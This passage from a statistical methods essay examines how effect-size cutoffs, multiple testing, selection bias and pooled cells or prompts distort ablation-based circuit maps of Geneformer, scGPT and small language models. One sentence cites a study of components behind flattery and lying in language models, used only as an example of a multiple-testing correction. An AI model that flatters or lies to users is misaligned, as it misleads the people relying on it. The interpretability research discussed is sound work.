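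Kendiukhov attributes the difference to a mismatch between the features and the cells, since the chosen features were the ones that had looked most meaningful in K562 data. That may well be right, but greater variation in the effects could also explain some of the difference. An ablation probably has more varied effects across 88 cell types than across one cultured line, and more variation brings $d$ closer to zero even if the mean effect is the same. If the standard deviation tripled and the mean stayed the same, −3.84 would become −1.28, almost exactly the published figure. The paper gives values of $d$ but not the means, so we can't separate the two explanations.

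Conversely, a tiny change has a very large $d$ if it is nearly identical in every cell. The paper calls its effect sizes "substantial" because the average $d$ is 1.05, but this only means that the mean change is about as large as its variation between cells. The change could still be a small fraction of the later feature's normal activity.

### The 70% rule is a second cutoff

The consistency rule sounds like an independent check on the first rule. For bell-shaped effects it is nearly the same check. If the effects have mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of cells with the same sign as the mean is

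$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|}{s}\right) = \Phi(|d|),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Setting this to 0.7 gives $d$ = 0.52. The consistency rule is therefore slightly stricter than the cutoff of 0.5, and extra cells can't help an effect of 0.3 to pass it either, because such an effect has the same sign in only 62% of cells.

The two rules give different results when the effects are not bell-shaped. Suppose ablating a feature lowers a later one by exactly 1 unit in 60% of cells and does nothing in the rest. The mean is −0.6, the standard deviation is 0.49 and $d$ is −1.22, so the effect passes the first rule easily. But its true consistency is 60%, however many cells the researcher adds. With 20 cells, the sample reaches the required consistency by luck about 13% of the time. With 200 cells, this falls to about 0.2%. One would expect this pattern from a feature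 for a temporary state, such as cell division, and the consistency rule removes it.

The same applies to the ablated feature. If it is inactive in more than 30% of cells and those cells count as zeros, none of its effects can reach the required consistency in the population, so the feature should have no edges.

How common this is depends on how activity is spread over the genes in a cell. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* reports an average of 2,028 gene positions per K562 cell. With 32 of 4,608 features active at each position, the average feature is active at about 14 positions per cell, so most features should appear in most cells. A feature active at an average of 1.2 positions per cell, spread at random, is missing from 30% of cells ($e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$). If the exhaustive study's threshold of 0.001 counts positions, a feature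 at the threshold is active at about two positions in an average cell and would be missing from 13% of cells, or from many more if its activity is clustered.

The features in the selective study seem to have avoided this problem. Tracing 30 features over 200 cells takes 6,000 ablated runs and 200 clean ones, 6,200 in all. The paper lists 6,200 runs for layers 5, 11 and 15, and 6,176 for layer 0. The missing 24 are most likely runs that the program skipped because the feature was inactive in that cell. If so, the 30 features in layer 5 were active in all 200 cells. This explanation leaves open whether a skipped cell counts as a zero or is left out of the average, which matters a good deal for the rarer features in the exhaustive study.

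The number of cells also changes the consistency rule slightly, because "more than 70%" means at least 141 of 200 cells (70.5%) but at least 15 of 20 (75%). A pair with a true $d$ of 0.92, the median among the selective study's edges, fails this rule in about 13% of samples of 20 cells and almost never in samples of 200.

### Why the edges per feature fell from 1,737 to 343

Losing some strong edges in this way would reduce the count, as the exhaustive study suggests. But with fewer cells, noise also lifts some pairs from below the cutoff to above it. If there are many more weak effects than strong ones, more pairs rise above the cutoff than fall below it, and the number of edges goes up.

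Suppose, as an invented example, that ablating a feature affects 800 features in some later layer, 100 with a true $d$ of 0.6, 200 with 0.4 and 500 with 0.3. With 200 cells, the two rules together keep about 90 of them, mostly from the first group. With 20 cells, they keep about 150, mostly from the two weaker groups. These counts exclude any false edges to features with no effect, which would raise the 20-cell count. With a different mix of effect sizes, the rules could keep fewer features with 20 cells than with 200, so low power alone doesn't predict a drop.

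The figure of 1,737 also uses the wrong divisor. It is the selective study's stated total of 52,116 edges divided by 30, the number of features ablated per layer, but that total comes from 120 features in four layers. Dividing by 120 gives 434. A study of layer 5 should be compared with the selective study's result for that layer, 1,389 edges per feature, rather than with either average.

Those 1,389 edges go to 12 later layers, while the exhaustive study measured only three and reports 343 edges per feature. Per later layer, the selective study found 116 edges per feature and the exhaustive study found 114. The choice of denominator and the number of layers therefore account for the whole drop.

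The two studies agree about as closely on individual layers. The selective study found 191 edges per feature from layer 5 to layer 6, falling to 62 by layer 17. The exhaustive study found 171 per feature to layer 6 (about 695,000 in total), 109 to layer 11 (443,000) and 63 to layer 17 (256,000). The two counts differ by about 10% at layer 6 and hardly at all at layer 17. Effects also weaken with distance, and the three measured layers include the nearest and the farthest, so their average isn't far from that of all twelve.

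Equal edge counts don't show that 20 cells are as good as 200, because the two lists may contain different edges. Based on the table above, many of the edges found with 20 cells may be weaker effects detected by chance, while some genuine ones are missing. The two studies also ablated different features. The selective study used the 30 best-annotated features in the layer, while the exhaustive one averaged over thousands, including rare features that can have almost no edges. If well-annotated features have more edges than others, this difference would tend to hide an increase in the edge count caused by noise.

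The average of 116 is also imprecise, because 30 features are a small sample. Individual features in layer 5 had between 533 and 4,703 edges. For 30 values, a range that wide suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 1,000, although the distribution is clearly lopsided. The standard error of the mean is then about 190 edges, or 16 per later layer. It is therefore partly luck that 116 and 114 match so closely. The comparison does rule out the fivefold drop that 1,737 and 343 seem to show, but it could not rule out a difference of a quarter.

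The existing data should allow a much better test, which is to compare the 30 selected features' edges to layers 6, 11 and 17 in the two studies. If those features were active in every cell, they are almost certainly among the 4,065. The test would keep the features and layers the same and change only the cells, and it would show how many individual edges agree. Neither paper reports this comparison.

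### Are the most connected features unusually obscure?

The exhaustive study found that eight of the 20 most connected features had no match in the biological databases. One of its main conclusions was that choosing well-annotated features had biased the earlier work. The selective study did miss those eight features, since it considered only annotated ones.

Eight of the 20 hubs (40%) have no annotation, compared with 47.9% of all layer 5 features in the catalogue from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. A random draw of 20 features from that layer would include about 10 without annotations. The comparison is rough because the two papers label features differently, one using the 20 genes that activate a feature most and the other using the 50 genes that align best with its direction. The sample of hubs is also very small, so the 95% interval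 around 40% runs from 19% to 64%. Still, the comparison gives no sign that hubs lack annotations more often than other features do.

### The selective study's two totals

The selective study reports a total of 52,116 edges, but its counts for the four layers add up to 164,872. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its other experiments, including one on a second single-cell model, the 12-layer scGPT, suggest an explanation. The table below shows each experiment's stated total divided by its number of pairs of one ablated feature and one later layer.

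| Experiment | Combinations | Stated total | Edges per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 cells | 1,110 | 52,116 | 47.0 |
| Geneformer, K562 cells, multi-tissue autoencoders | 180 | 8,298 | 46.1 |
| Geneformer, mixed cells, multi-tissue autoencoders | 180 | 5,098 | 28.3 |
| scGPT, mixed cells | 630 | 31,380 | 49.8 |

Three of the four are just below 50, and none is above it. The simplest explanation is that the program saved at most 50 edges per combination when it built the combined graph. The fourth is from the experiment with the fewest edges, where many features would not have reached that limit. This is an inference from the totals, and the paper mentions no such limit.

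If this is right, and if the program saved the strongest 50, several of the headline results describe only the strongest edges. The average $d$ of 1.05 would be too high for edges in general, and the 80% share of negative edges might not hold for the rest. The comparison of scale would also change, because the exhaustive study describes its 1,393,850 edges as a 27-fold expansion over selective sampling, which is the ratio to 52,116. The ratio to 164,872 is about 8.5. The exhaustive study can't have used the same limit, since it averages 114 edges per combination.

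### Which standard deviation?

All the percentages above assume that $d$ uses the standard deviation of the *differences* between the clean and ablated runs. The calculation described in the selective paper supports this reading, although the paper uses the word "pooled". The exhaustive study describes its $d$ as between clean and ablated activations, which sounds more like a pooled standard deviation, an average of the spread in the two sets of runs. The published code should show which standard deviation was used.

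The choice could make a large difference. If the clean and ablated activity of a later feature have the same variance and a correlation of $r$ across cells, then

$$d_{\text{pooled}} = d_{\text{differences}} \times \sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.98, as in the earlier example of a paired experiment, the factor is 0.2, so a pooled $d$ of 0.5 would correspond to a $d$ of 2.5 computed on the paired differences. If effects are normally distributed across cells, an effect of that size has the same sign in more than 99% of them, so the consistency rule would exclude almost nothing more.

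The number of cells would also matter less. A cutoff of 2.5 is 11 standard errors from zero even with 20 cells, so an effect with a pooled $d$ of 0.3 would very rarely exceed it by chance. The 21% in the table would fall to nearly zero, and 20 cells would be enough for most pairs that aren't close to the cutoff. Weak effects would be even further below the cutoff, and adding cells would still not make them detectable.

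## Testing millions of feature pairs at once

The exhaustive Geneformer study checked about 56 million pairs of features for edges. A rule that rarely gives a false result for one pair can still give a very large number of false results across millions of pairs.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that 60 tests at the 5% level should give about 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives even if there are no real effects. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 95%.

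The rarer real effects are, the larger the share of reported effects that are false. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 pairs, of which 100 have a real effect, with 80% power and the usual 5% false-positive rate. The researcher finds about 80 of the real effects, plus about 495 false ones among the other 9,900 pairs, so about 86% of the reported effects are false.

### How many edges could chance produce?

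The exhaustive study ablated 4,065 features and measured 4,608 features in each of three later layers, for a total of 56,194,560 pairs (4,065 × 3 × 4,608). It selected edges by the 0.5 cutoff and the 70% consistency rule, without p-values or any correction for the number of pairs.

With 20 cells, an estimated $d$ of 0.5 corresponds to a p-value of 0.038. If no pair had any effect and the changes were normally distributed across cells, about 2.1 million pairs would pass the effect-size cutoff by chance. The study reported 1,393,850 edges.

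The figure of 2.1 million chance passes is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate. Under the same assumptions, the consistency rule removes roughly half of them, leaving about 1 million, or 1.8% of all pairs.

Many pairs can't pass at all. If a later feature is inactive in most cells, both with and without the ablation, its change there is exactly zero, and a zero doesn't count as agreeing with the mean. (Strongly lopsided effects can push the error rate the other way, so even the upper bound is approximate.)

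The normal model can't be right for every pair, because edges make up only 1.4% of pairs in layer 17, below the 1.8% that chance alone should give. They make up 3.7% of pairs in layer 6 and 2.4% in layer 11.

The 200-cell run gives another reason to doubt the normal model's prediction of about 80 chance edges per feature in the 20-cell run. With 200 cells, the p-value at the cutoff is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so the expected number of chance passes across that study's 5.1 million pairs is about 0.0001. The 200-cell run still found 62 edges per ablated feature from layer 5 to layer 17, compared with 63 in the 20-cell run. If the two sets of features are at all alike, few of those 63 edges are likely to be due to chance.

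The chance passes are also not independent, because every pair uses the same 20 cells and many later features respond together. The expected number of chance passes stays the same, but the actual number is much less predictable, so one ablated feature could have hundreds of chance edges while another has none. The number of edges per feature ranged from 0 to 2,138, and 72 features had more than 1,000. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* interprets this long tail as computational hubs, but correlated chance passes could account for some of it.

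These figures again assume that $d$ uses the standard deviation of the differences. If it used the pooled standard deviation and the runs were highly correlated, pairs would rarely pass by chance, even with 20 cells.

### Two corrections and what they cost

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. For $m$ tests at an overall level $\alpha$, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. The probability of even one false positive is then at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$, whether or not the tests are independent. For the 56 million Geneformer pairs, the threshold is 0.05/56,194,560, or about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

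This is a very strict standard for a screen, where a researcher may be happy to accept some false edges in a long list. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of reported effects that are false. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, sets it out as follows. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and find the largest rank $r$ for which

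$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{\alpha r}{m}.$$

The researcher then reports the $r$ effects with the smallest p-values. The more small p-values there are, the more lenient the threshold becomes. If 1% of the Geneformer pairs passed at $\alpha$ = 0.05, the threshold would be 0.0005, more than 500,000 times as high as Bonferroni's.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. For twenty years, statisticians widely believed that it also held for two-sided tests on normal data with any correlations, which is close to the situation in an ablation screen. Dobriban disproved this in July 2026 with a proof found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. In the counterexample, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% when the nominal level is 1%. The excess is tiny, but the result doesn't rule out larger ones elsewhere. Dividing $\alpha$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which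 is about 18.4 for 56 million tests, gives a guarantee under any dependence.

The table shows how much each rule reduces power, calculated with the t-distribution. The columns for 20 and 200 cells give the smallest true $d$ that a study detects with 80% power.

| Rule | Largest p-value that counts | Detectable $d$, 20 cells | Detectable $d$, 200 cells | Cells needed for $d$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
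| One test at 5% | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, if 1% of pairs pass | 0.0005 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 81 |
| The same, safe under any dependence | 0.000027 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 111 |
| Bonferroni | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 | 0.52 | 213 |

The normal formula gives 195 cells for the Bonferroni case, and the t correction raises this to 213. The number of cells needed rises slowly with the number of tests, so going from one test to 56 million requires only about six times as many. The selective study's 200 cells would have been nearly enough for the strictest correction on all the exhaustive study's pairs, at least for effects of 0.5. With 20 cells, only very large effects would remain significant after that correction.

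Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power only slightly when there are few tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of components behind flattery and lying in language models, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 18 tests across six models and three kinds of intervention. Fourteen remained significant, most with corrected p-values far below 0.05.

### Why the surviving effects look too strong

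A correction limits how many false effects get through, but it doesn't fix the estimated sizes of the effects that do. A study that reports only estimates above a cutoff keeps those that chance pushed above it and drops those that chance pushed below it. The next table applies the 0.5 cutoff to 20 cells and ignores the consistency rule.

| True $d$ | Average size of the estimates that pass |
|---|---|
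| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 |

When a true $d$ of 0.3 passes, its estimate is therefore more than twice as large on average. (The average would be 0.62 if the researcher knew the standard deviation exactly.) Among the edges that pass, it's also almost impossible to tell an effect of 0.4 from no effect by looking at the estimate. With 200 cells, a true $d$ of 0.6 passes with an average estimate of about 0.62, so the exaggeration is negligible.

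The same thing happens with ordinary significance tests. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* simulated 100,000 t-tests at each of several sample sizes, with a true difference of 1.0. Among the significant results, the average estimate was about 1.4 when power was 0.46 and about 1.8 when power was 0.22.

The problem can be worse in real data. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* drew small samples from a large dataset of brain recordings and compared the results with those from the full dataset. With 30 people, the average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had estimated effects more than five times too large. The study measured effects as a share of variance, which grows roughly with the square of $d$, so a factor of five corresponds to about 2.2 in $d$.

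For the same sample size, a stricter correction exaggerates significant effects even more. Under Bonferroni with 20 cells, an estimate has to reach about 2.5 to be significant, so a significant estimate of an effect whose true $d$ is 0.5 would be at least five times too large.

### Measuring false positives instead of assuming them

The estimate of 1 million chance edges assumes a normal distribution, which the features clearly don't follow. A researcher can instead measure the number of chance edges by flipping signs at random. For each of the 20 cells, the researcher tosses a coin and, on tails, reverses the sign of every change measured in that cell. The researcher then recomputes $d$ and the consistency for all pairs and counts the edges. If a pair has no effect and its changes are symmetric around zero, the flipped data are as likely as the real data, so any edge that appears is due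 to chance. Using the same coin toss for every pair in a cell preserves the zeros and the correlations between features.

Repeating this a few hundred times would show how many edges arise by chance and how much that number varies. It requires no extra model runs, but it does require each cell's effects separately, and both Geneformer studies kept only running totals. Storing all 56 million effects for each of 20 cells would take about 4.5 gigabytes. Alternatively, the program could choose the random flips in advance and keep running totals for the flipped data too.

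Sign flips work better for estimating the total number of false edges than for testing single pairs. Twenty cells have only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. That is too large to pass the Bonferroni threshold, however strong a pair's effect, and passing would take at least 32 cells.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a method called knockoffs to account for chance findings. Enkhbayar tested 512 highly active features in the small language model Pythia-70M to find those that help predict whether a film review is positive. Each feature was paired with an artificial copy that had similar correlations but no link to the reviews' labels. A feature counted as a discovery only if it predicted the labels better than its copy by a wide enough margin, which depended on how often copies did better than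 originals. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow, because a feature that carries signal can still fail the test if the test lacks power. The method also measures only whether features predict the label, not the effect of ablating them.

The most direct check is to retest the edges on a second sample of cells. If a pair has no effect, an edge found in one sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of passing the size cutoff again in the same direction. The chance is 21% for a true $d$ of 0.3 and 67% for 0.6. The share of edges that pass again therefore gives a rough idea of the mix of null, small and larger effects in the first list, and the new estimates are not inflated by selection.

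Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of interventions on another 1,755. One of their selection methods used Benjamini–Hochberg. They tested whether each feature's activity was associated with the model's output, but this association often predicted the effect of ablation poorly. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, the procedure selected 39 features for a question about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

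### Real effects that aren't specific to the feature

These checks don't show whether an edge depends on the particular feature ablated. Almost any disturbance of a layer will change something in later layers, and with enough cells those changes will be statistically significant. To estimate how many edges arise this way, a researcher can remove a random direction of the same size, at the same positions and in the same cells, and count the edges that result.

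*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that this background can be large. It used a gradient-based estimate of patching to count the autoencoder features whose effect on the model exceeded a fixed threshold. The trained autoencoder had 328 such features. The count was still 225, or 69% of the original, when random directions replaced the learned ones that translate features back into the model's activity.

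*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found almost no background. It compared each feature tied to a single token with five random controls, drawn from the autoencoder's other features and matched for strength of activity. Ablating the controls had practically no effect on the tokens' scores. The two studies used different controls, and the second measured one specific output, which a random feature is unlikely to affect. Kendiukhov's tracing is more like the first study, since it counts changes in any of thousands of later features. A random-direction control would be especially useful there, but neither Geneformer paper reports one for its edge counts.

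### Dead salmon and random networks

The brain-imaging analysis of a dead salmon found apparent emotional responses because it tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The study tested whether the main patterns of activity in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion across 300 sentences from film reviews. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, although a random network has learned nothing about opinions. The study deliberately made no correction for multiple testing. According to the paper, a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction should remove these results.

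For the comparison with random networks that the study recommends in harder cases, the researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomized copies, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}.$$

With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are just enough for one test at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 56 million pairs would need more than a billion copies. This comparison therefore suits a summary, such as the total number of edges, much better than individual pairs.

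The study applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the opinion better than guessing, with large effects. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomized copies. The numbers that represent each word at the input already contained much of the information, and the random layers preserved it.

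Some findings hold up under the comparison. In another language model, Pythia-160M, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The input already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers raised it slightly, so the final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

Those experiments involved probes, but ablation studies can have the same problem even after a strict correction. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) suppressed groups of neurons in very small networks and tested which other neurons changed, using a Bonferroni correction. The trained networks had large, many-sided structures of linked neurons, but networks with random weights had structures of comparable size. In one of the two designs, five of the twelve structures from random networks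 were larger than their trained counterparts. The links were real effects of the interventions, but their number and complexity were not evidence that the network had learned them.

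## When cells, tokens and prompts are not independent observations

The sample-size formulas so far assume that the inputs are independent, but inputs often come in groups. A prompt contains many tokens, a template (a sentence with blanks to fill in) generates many prompts, and a tissue donor supplies many cells. If an ablation has similar effects on inputs from the same group, 200 inputs may carry no more information than 30 or 40 independent ones.

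### How much information a group contains

Suppose each group supplies $m$ inputs and the per-input effects have variance $s^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two effects from the same group. This is the *intraclass correlation*, which equals the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The sum of the $m$ effects has variance $ms^2$ from the effects themselves, plus a covariance of $\rho s^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the group's mean:

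$$\frac{s^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of inputs by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent inputs that would estimate the mean equally well. For $k$ groups of equal size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If 200 cells come from four donors, 50 from each, and $\rho$ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the effective sample size is 200/5.9, or about 34. If the true mean effect is zero and the researcher treats all 200 cells as independent, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 42% of the time.

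| Donors | Cells per donor | Total cells | Design effect | Effective sample size | Detectable $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 14 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 5.9 | 34 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 25.9 | 38.6 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 250.9 | 39.9 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 1.9 | 105 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 1.4 | 143 | 0.24 |

The last column assumes $\rho$ = 0.1, 80% power and a t-test on the donors' average effects. Four averages provide very little data on how much donors differ, so the smallest effect the test can detect is a $d$ of 0.73, compared with about 0.5 for a test on 34 independent cells.

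Adding cells from the same four donors soon stops improving power, because the effective sample size can never exceed $k/\rho$, the number of donors divided by the intraclass correlation, which is 40 here. Going from 200 to 10,000 cells takes 50 times the computation and barely reduces the smallest detectable effect. Spreading the original 200 cells over 20 donors reduces that effect by more than half, with no extra runs of the model.

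### What biologists found when they counted cells instead of people

Treating inputs from the same group as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* (Hafner, Sturm and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five tissue samples per condition and 1,000 cells per sample. Even with $\rho$ as low as 0.05, the variance is about 51 times what it would be for independent cells, so the 5,000 cells per condition are worth about 98 independent ones.

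Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, simulated comparisons of gene activity between two groups of people with no real difference between them. With five people per group, a common test that ignored which person each cell came from gave false positives 56% of the time with 50 cells per person, and 86% with 500. With 40 people per group and 500 cells per person, the rate was still 89%. Adding a term for differences between people reduced the test's false positive rate to 4–7%.

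Removing those differences beforehand with a program for correcting laboratory batch effects didn't work either. With five people per group, the false-positive rate after correction was 64–80%. The correction removes the variation between people, which the test uses to estimate how reliable the result is.

For a correct test, adding people was the best way to gain power. Zimmerman and colleagues found little benefit from more than 100 cells per person once each group had more than about 20 people. This fits the formula, since 100 cells provide 92% of the information available from one person when $\rho$ is 0.1.

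Researchers disagree about the best correction. Pseudobulk averages the cells from each person and analyses the averages, while a mixed model keeps the individual cells and estimates the variation between people separately. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, corrected what they saw as flaws in the 2021 simulations and found that averaging did better. In a published reply, Zimmerman, Evans and Langefeld (2022) called this a minor point because both methods account for the correlation. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* compared 18 methods and also favoured averaging overall.

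These error rates don't carry over directly to ablation studies. The simulations compared different people, so every difference in gene activity between people added noise. An ablation study compares each cell with itself, which cancels any difference that is the same in the clean and ablated runs. The relevant $\rho$ is the correlation between the ablation's *effects* on the cells, which could be much lower than the correlation in their gene activity.

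Neither Geneformer study reports this correlation. Their main samples come from a single cell line, K562, so the data can't show how much effects vary between lines. Counting 200 cells as 200 observations is reasonable for a claim about K562 cells grown under the same conditions, but for a claim about human cells in general, the 200 cells are a sample from only one group.

### Tokens from the same response

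Tokens can cause even greater overcounting, because a single response or cell contains hundreds or thousands of them. In a 2025 demonstration, a researcher gave 50 multiple-choice questions to a small language model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, and recorded the activity in layer 10 at every token of its responses, which produced more than 10,000 data points. The researcher then trained a simple classifier on some of the tokens to identify which response each came from. On the remaining tokens, it was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A different type of classifier reached 65%.

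Suppose someone used the same data to test whether a classifier can predict from the activity that the model's final answer will be wrong. If tokens from one response appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can match the test tokens to that response and output the label it learned in training. It could score very well without having learned anything about errors in general. Putting all tokens from a response in the same set prevents this.

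For significance tests, the simplest fix is to average within each response, or to calculate one result per response. The same researcher compared two measures of how sentences in a model's reasoning affect each other, using 20 responses with 1,000 to 40,000 pairs of values each. Pooling all the pairs would have given a tiny p-value even if the measures agreed in 11 responses and disagreed in 9. Calculated separately for each response, the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20. If positive and negative results were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000, so the evidence is still strong.

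Kendiukhov's ablation studies avoid this problem by counting cells as observations, but one analysis in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* appears not to. For each of 100 genes, Kendiukhov took 20 cells in which biologists had turned that gene down and compared them with 100,000 control positions to test which features responded. A position is one gene in one cell. Cells average about 2,000 positions, so the 20 cells supply about 40,000 data points. If $\rho$ between positions in a cell is 0.01, these data points are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones, and if it is 0.1, about 200.

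The study also required an effect size above 0.5, which rules out differences that are significant only because there are so many observations. But a few unusual cells among the 20 could still produce a large difference. A safer test would average each feature over the positions in a cell, then compare the 20 perturbed cells with a set of control cells.

### Templates that use different circuits

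Prompts are usually grouped by template. Suppose the researcher in the invented attention-head example now tests 200 prompts, 50 from each of four templates. The mean change in logit difference is again −0.3 and the standard deviation 0.4, but the template means are −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.0.

If all 200 prompts were independent, the mean would be 10.6 standard errors from zero. With the four averages as the data, their standard deviation is 0.26, the standard error is 0.13 and the mean is only 2.3 standard errors from zero. A t-test on four values requires 3.18, so the result isn't significant. (The 15 comparisons in Makou and colleagues' power calculation were similarly not fully independent.)

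The mean also depends on how many prompts come from each template. The head has no effect on average in the fourth template and twice the overall mean effect in the first. With 125 prompts from the first template and 25 from each of the others, the mean would have been −0.45 for the same model.

Wu and colleagues found this in real models when they traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification and comparing years. The circuits differed by template, most clearly for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where they formed the two separate groups already mentioned. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways.

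They also applied the circuit from one prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", to another, "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular verb such as "likes". The two prompts' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave singular verbs 0.12 more probability than plural verbs. With only the first prompt's circuit active, it gave plural verbs 0.22 more probability than singular verbs.

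This result shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but it doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' interpretation that the circuit pushed the model the wrong way. In their method, everything outside the circuit keeps its activity from a corrupted prompt, here "The teachers the parents", which itself calls for a plural verb. A circuit that did nothing would therefore also leave the model favouring plurals. The paper doesn't give the score for the corrupted prompt, so we can't tell whether the circuit reversed the effect. Transfer worked fairly well in the other direction, where the second prompt's circuit preserved 73% of the full model's preference on the first prompt.

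Differences between templates are not always this large. Wu and colleagues also tested small models trained on computer code, using circuits with about 5% of all connections. In an ordinary (non-sparse) model, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 for choosing the right closing quotation mark and 0.39 for a task about if-statements. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.37 share 54% of their connections. Random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.03. A pooled average could describe the shared part reasonably well.

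*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) studied indirect object identification in four languages. The models reused the same components across languages, but the signals passed between those components were often specific to one language. Pooling data across languages may therefore be acceptable when ablating whole attention heads but misleading when ablating the features that carry those signals.

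### From one cell line to 88 cell types

Kendiukhov's comparison of 200 K562 cells with 200 cells from mixed tissue is a similar case in biology. The mixed sample had 67 immune cells of 41 types, 67 kidney cells of 13 types and 66 lung cells of 34 types, so most types had only one or two cells.

Kendiukhov reports three to five times fewer edges per ablated feature. Among the reported edges, the average size of $d$ fell from 0.98 to 0.72, and the share with a $d$ above 1.0 fell from 34.4% to 10.4%. The drop in the average understates the weakening because it excludes every edge that fell below the cutoff of 0.5.

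Kendiukhov chose the features by the quality of their annotations in K562 data and suggests that they therefore matter less in other cells. Greater variation between cells, the other possible explanation, could also contribute. If the link between two DNA-damage features had its full K562 strength in 67% of the mixed cells and no effect in the rest, its $d$ would fall from −3.84 to −1.30, as observed. Such a link would narrowly fail the 70% consistency rule, so if the real one still counted as an edge, the remaining cells probably had a weak effect rather than none.

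The consistency rule also makes links that exist in only one tissue hard to find in the mixed sample. Suppose a link is perfectly consistent in immune cells, which are a third of the sample. If the other cells change at random in either direction, about half of them match the immune cells by chance, which brings the total to 67%, and the link would usually fail the rule. If the other cells don't change at all, the total is 33% and the link would always fail.

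This affects one of Kendiukhov's conclusions. Kendiukhov identifies 201 "immune-specific" links between biological processes, 89% of which are absent from the K562 results, and takes them as evidence of tissue-specific pathways. The "immune-specific" label comes from the names of the processes. Because the links had to be consistent across the whole mixed sample, most of them probably aren't confined to immune cells.

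Keeping separate running totals for the three tissues would answer the question without extra forward passes. Each tissue has enough cells to detect a $d$ of about 0.35 with an ordinary test. Separate means and standard deviations would also show whether effects became smaller or just more variable. Analysing all 88 types separately would need a much larger sample.

### When pooling more cells made the results worse

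More cells can also make a list of links between genes less accurate. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this in the single-cell model scGPT. The study scored each pair of genes using the model's attention weights, not ablation. These weights determine how much the model draws on one gene when processing another. It then compared each gene's 100 highest-scoring targets with TRRUST, a database of known gene regulation.

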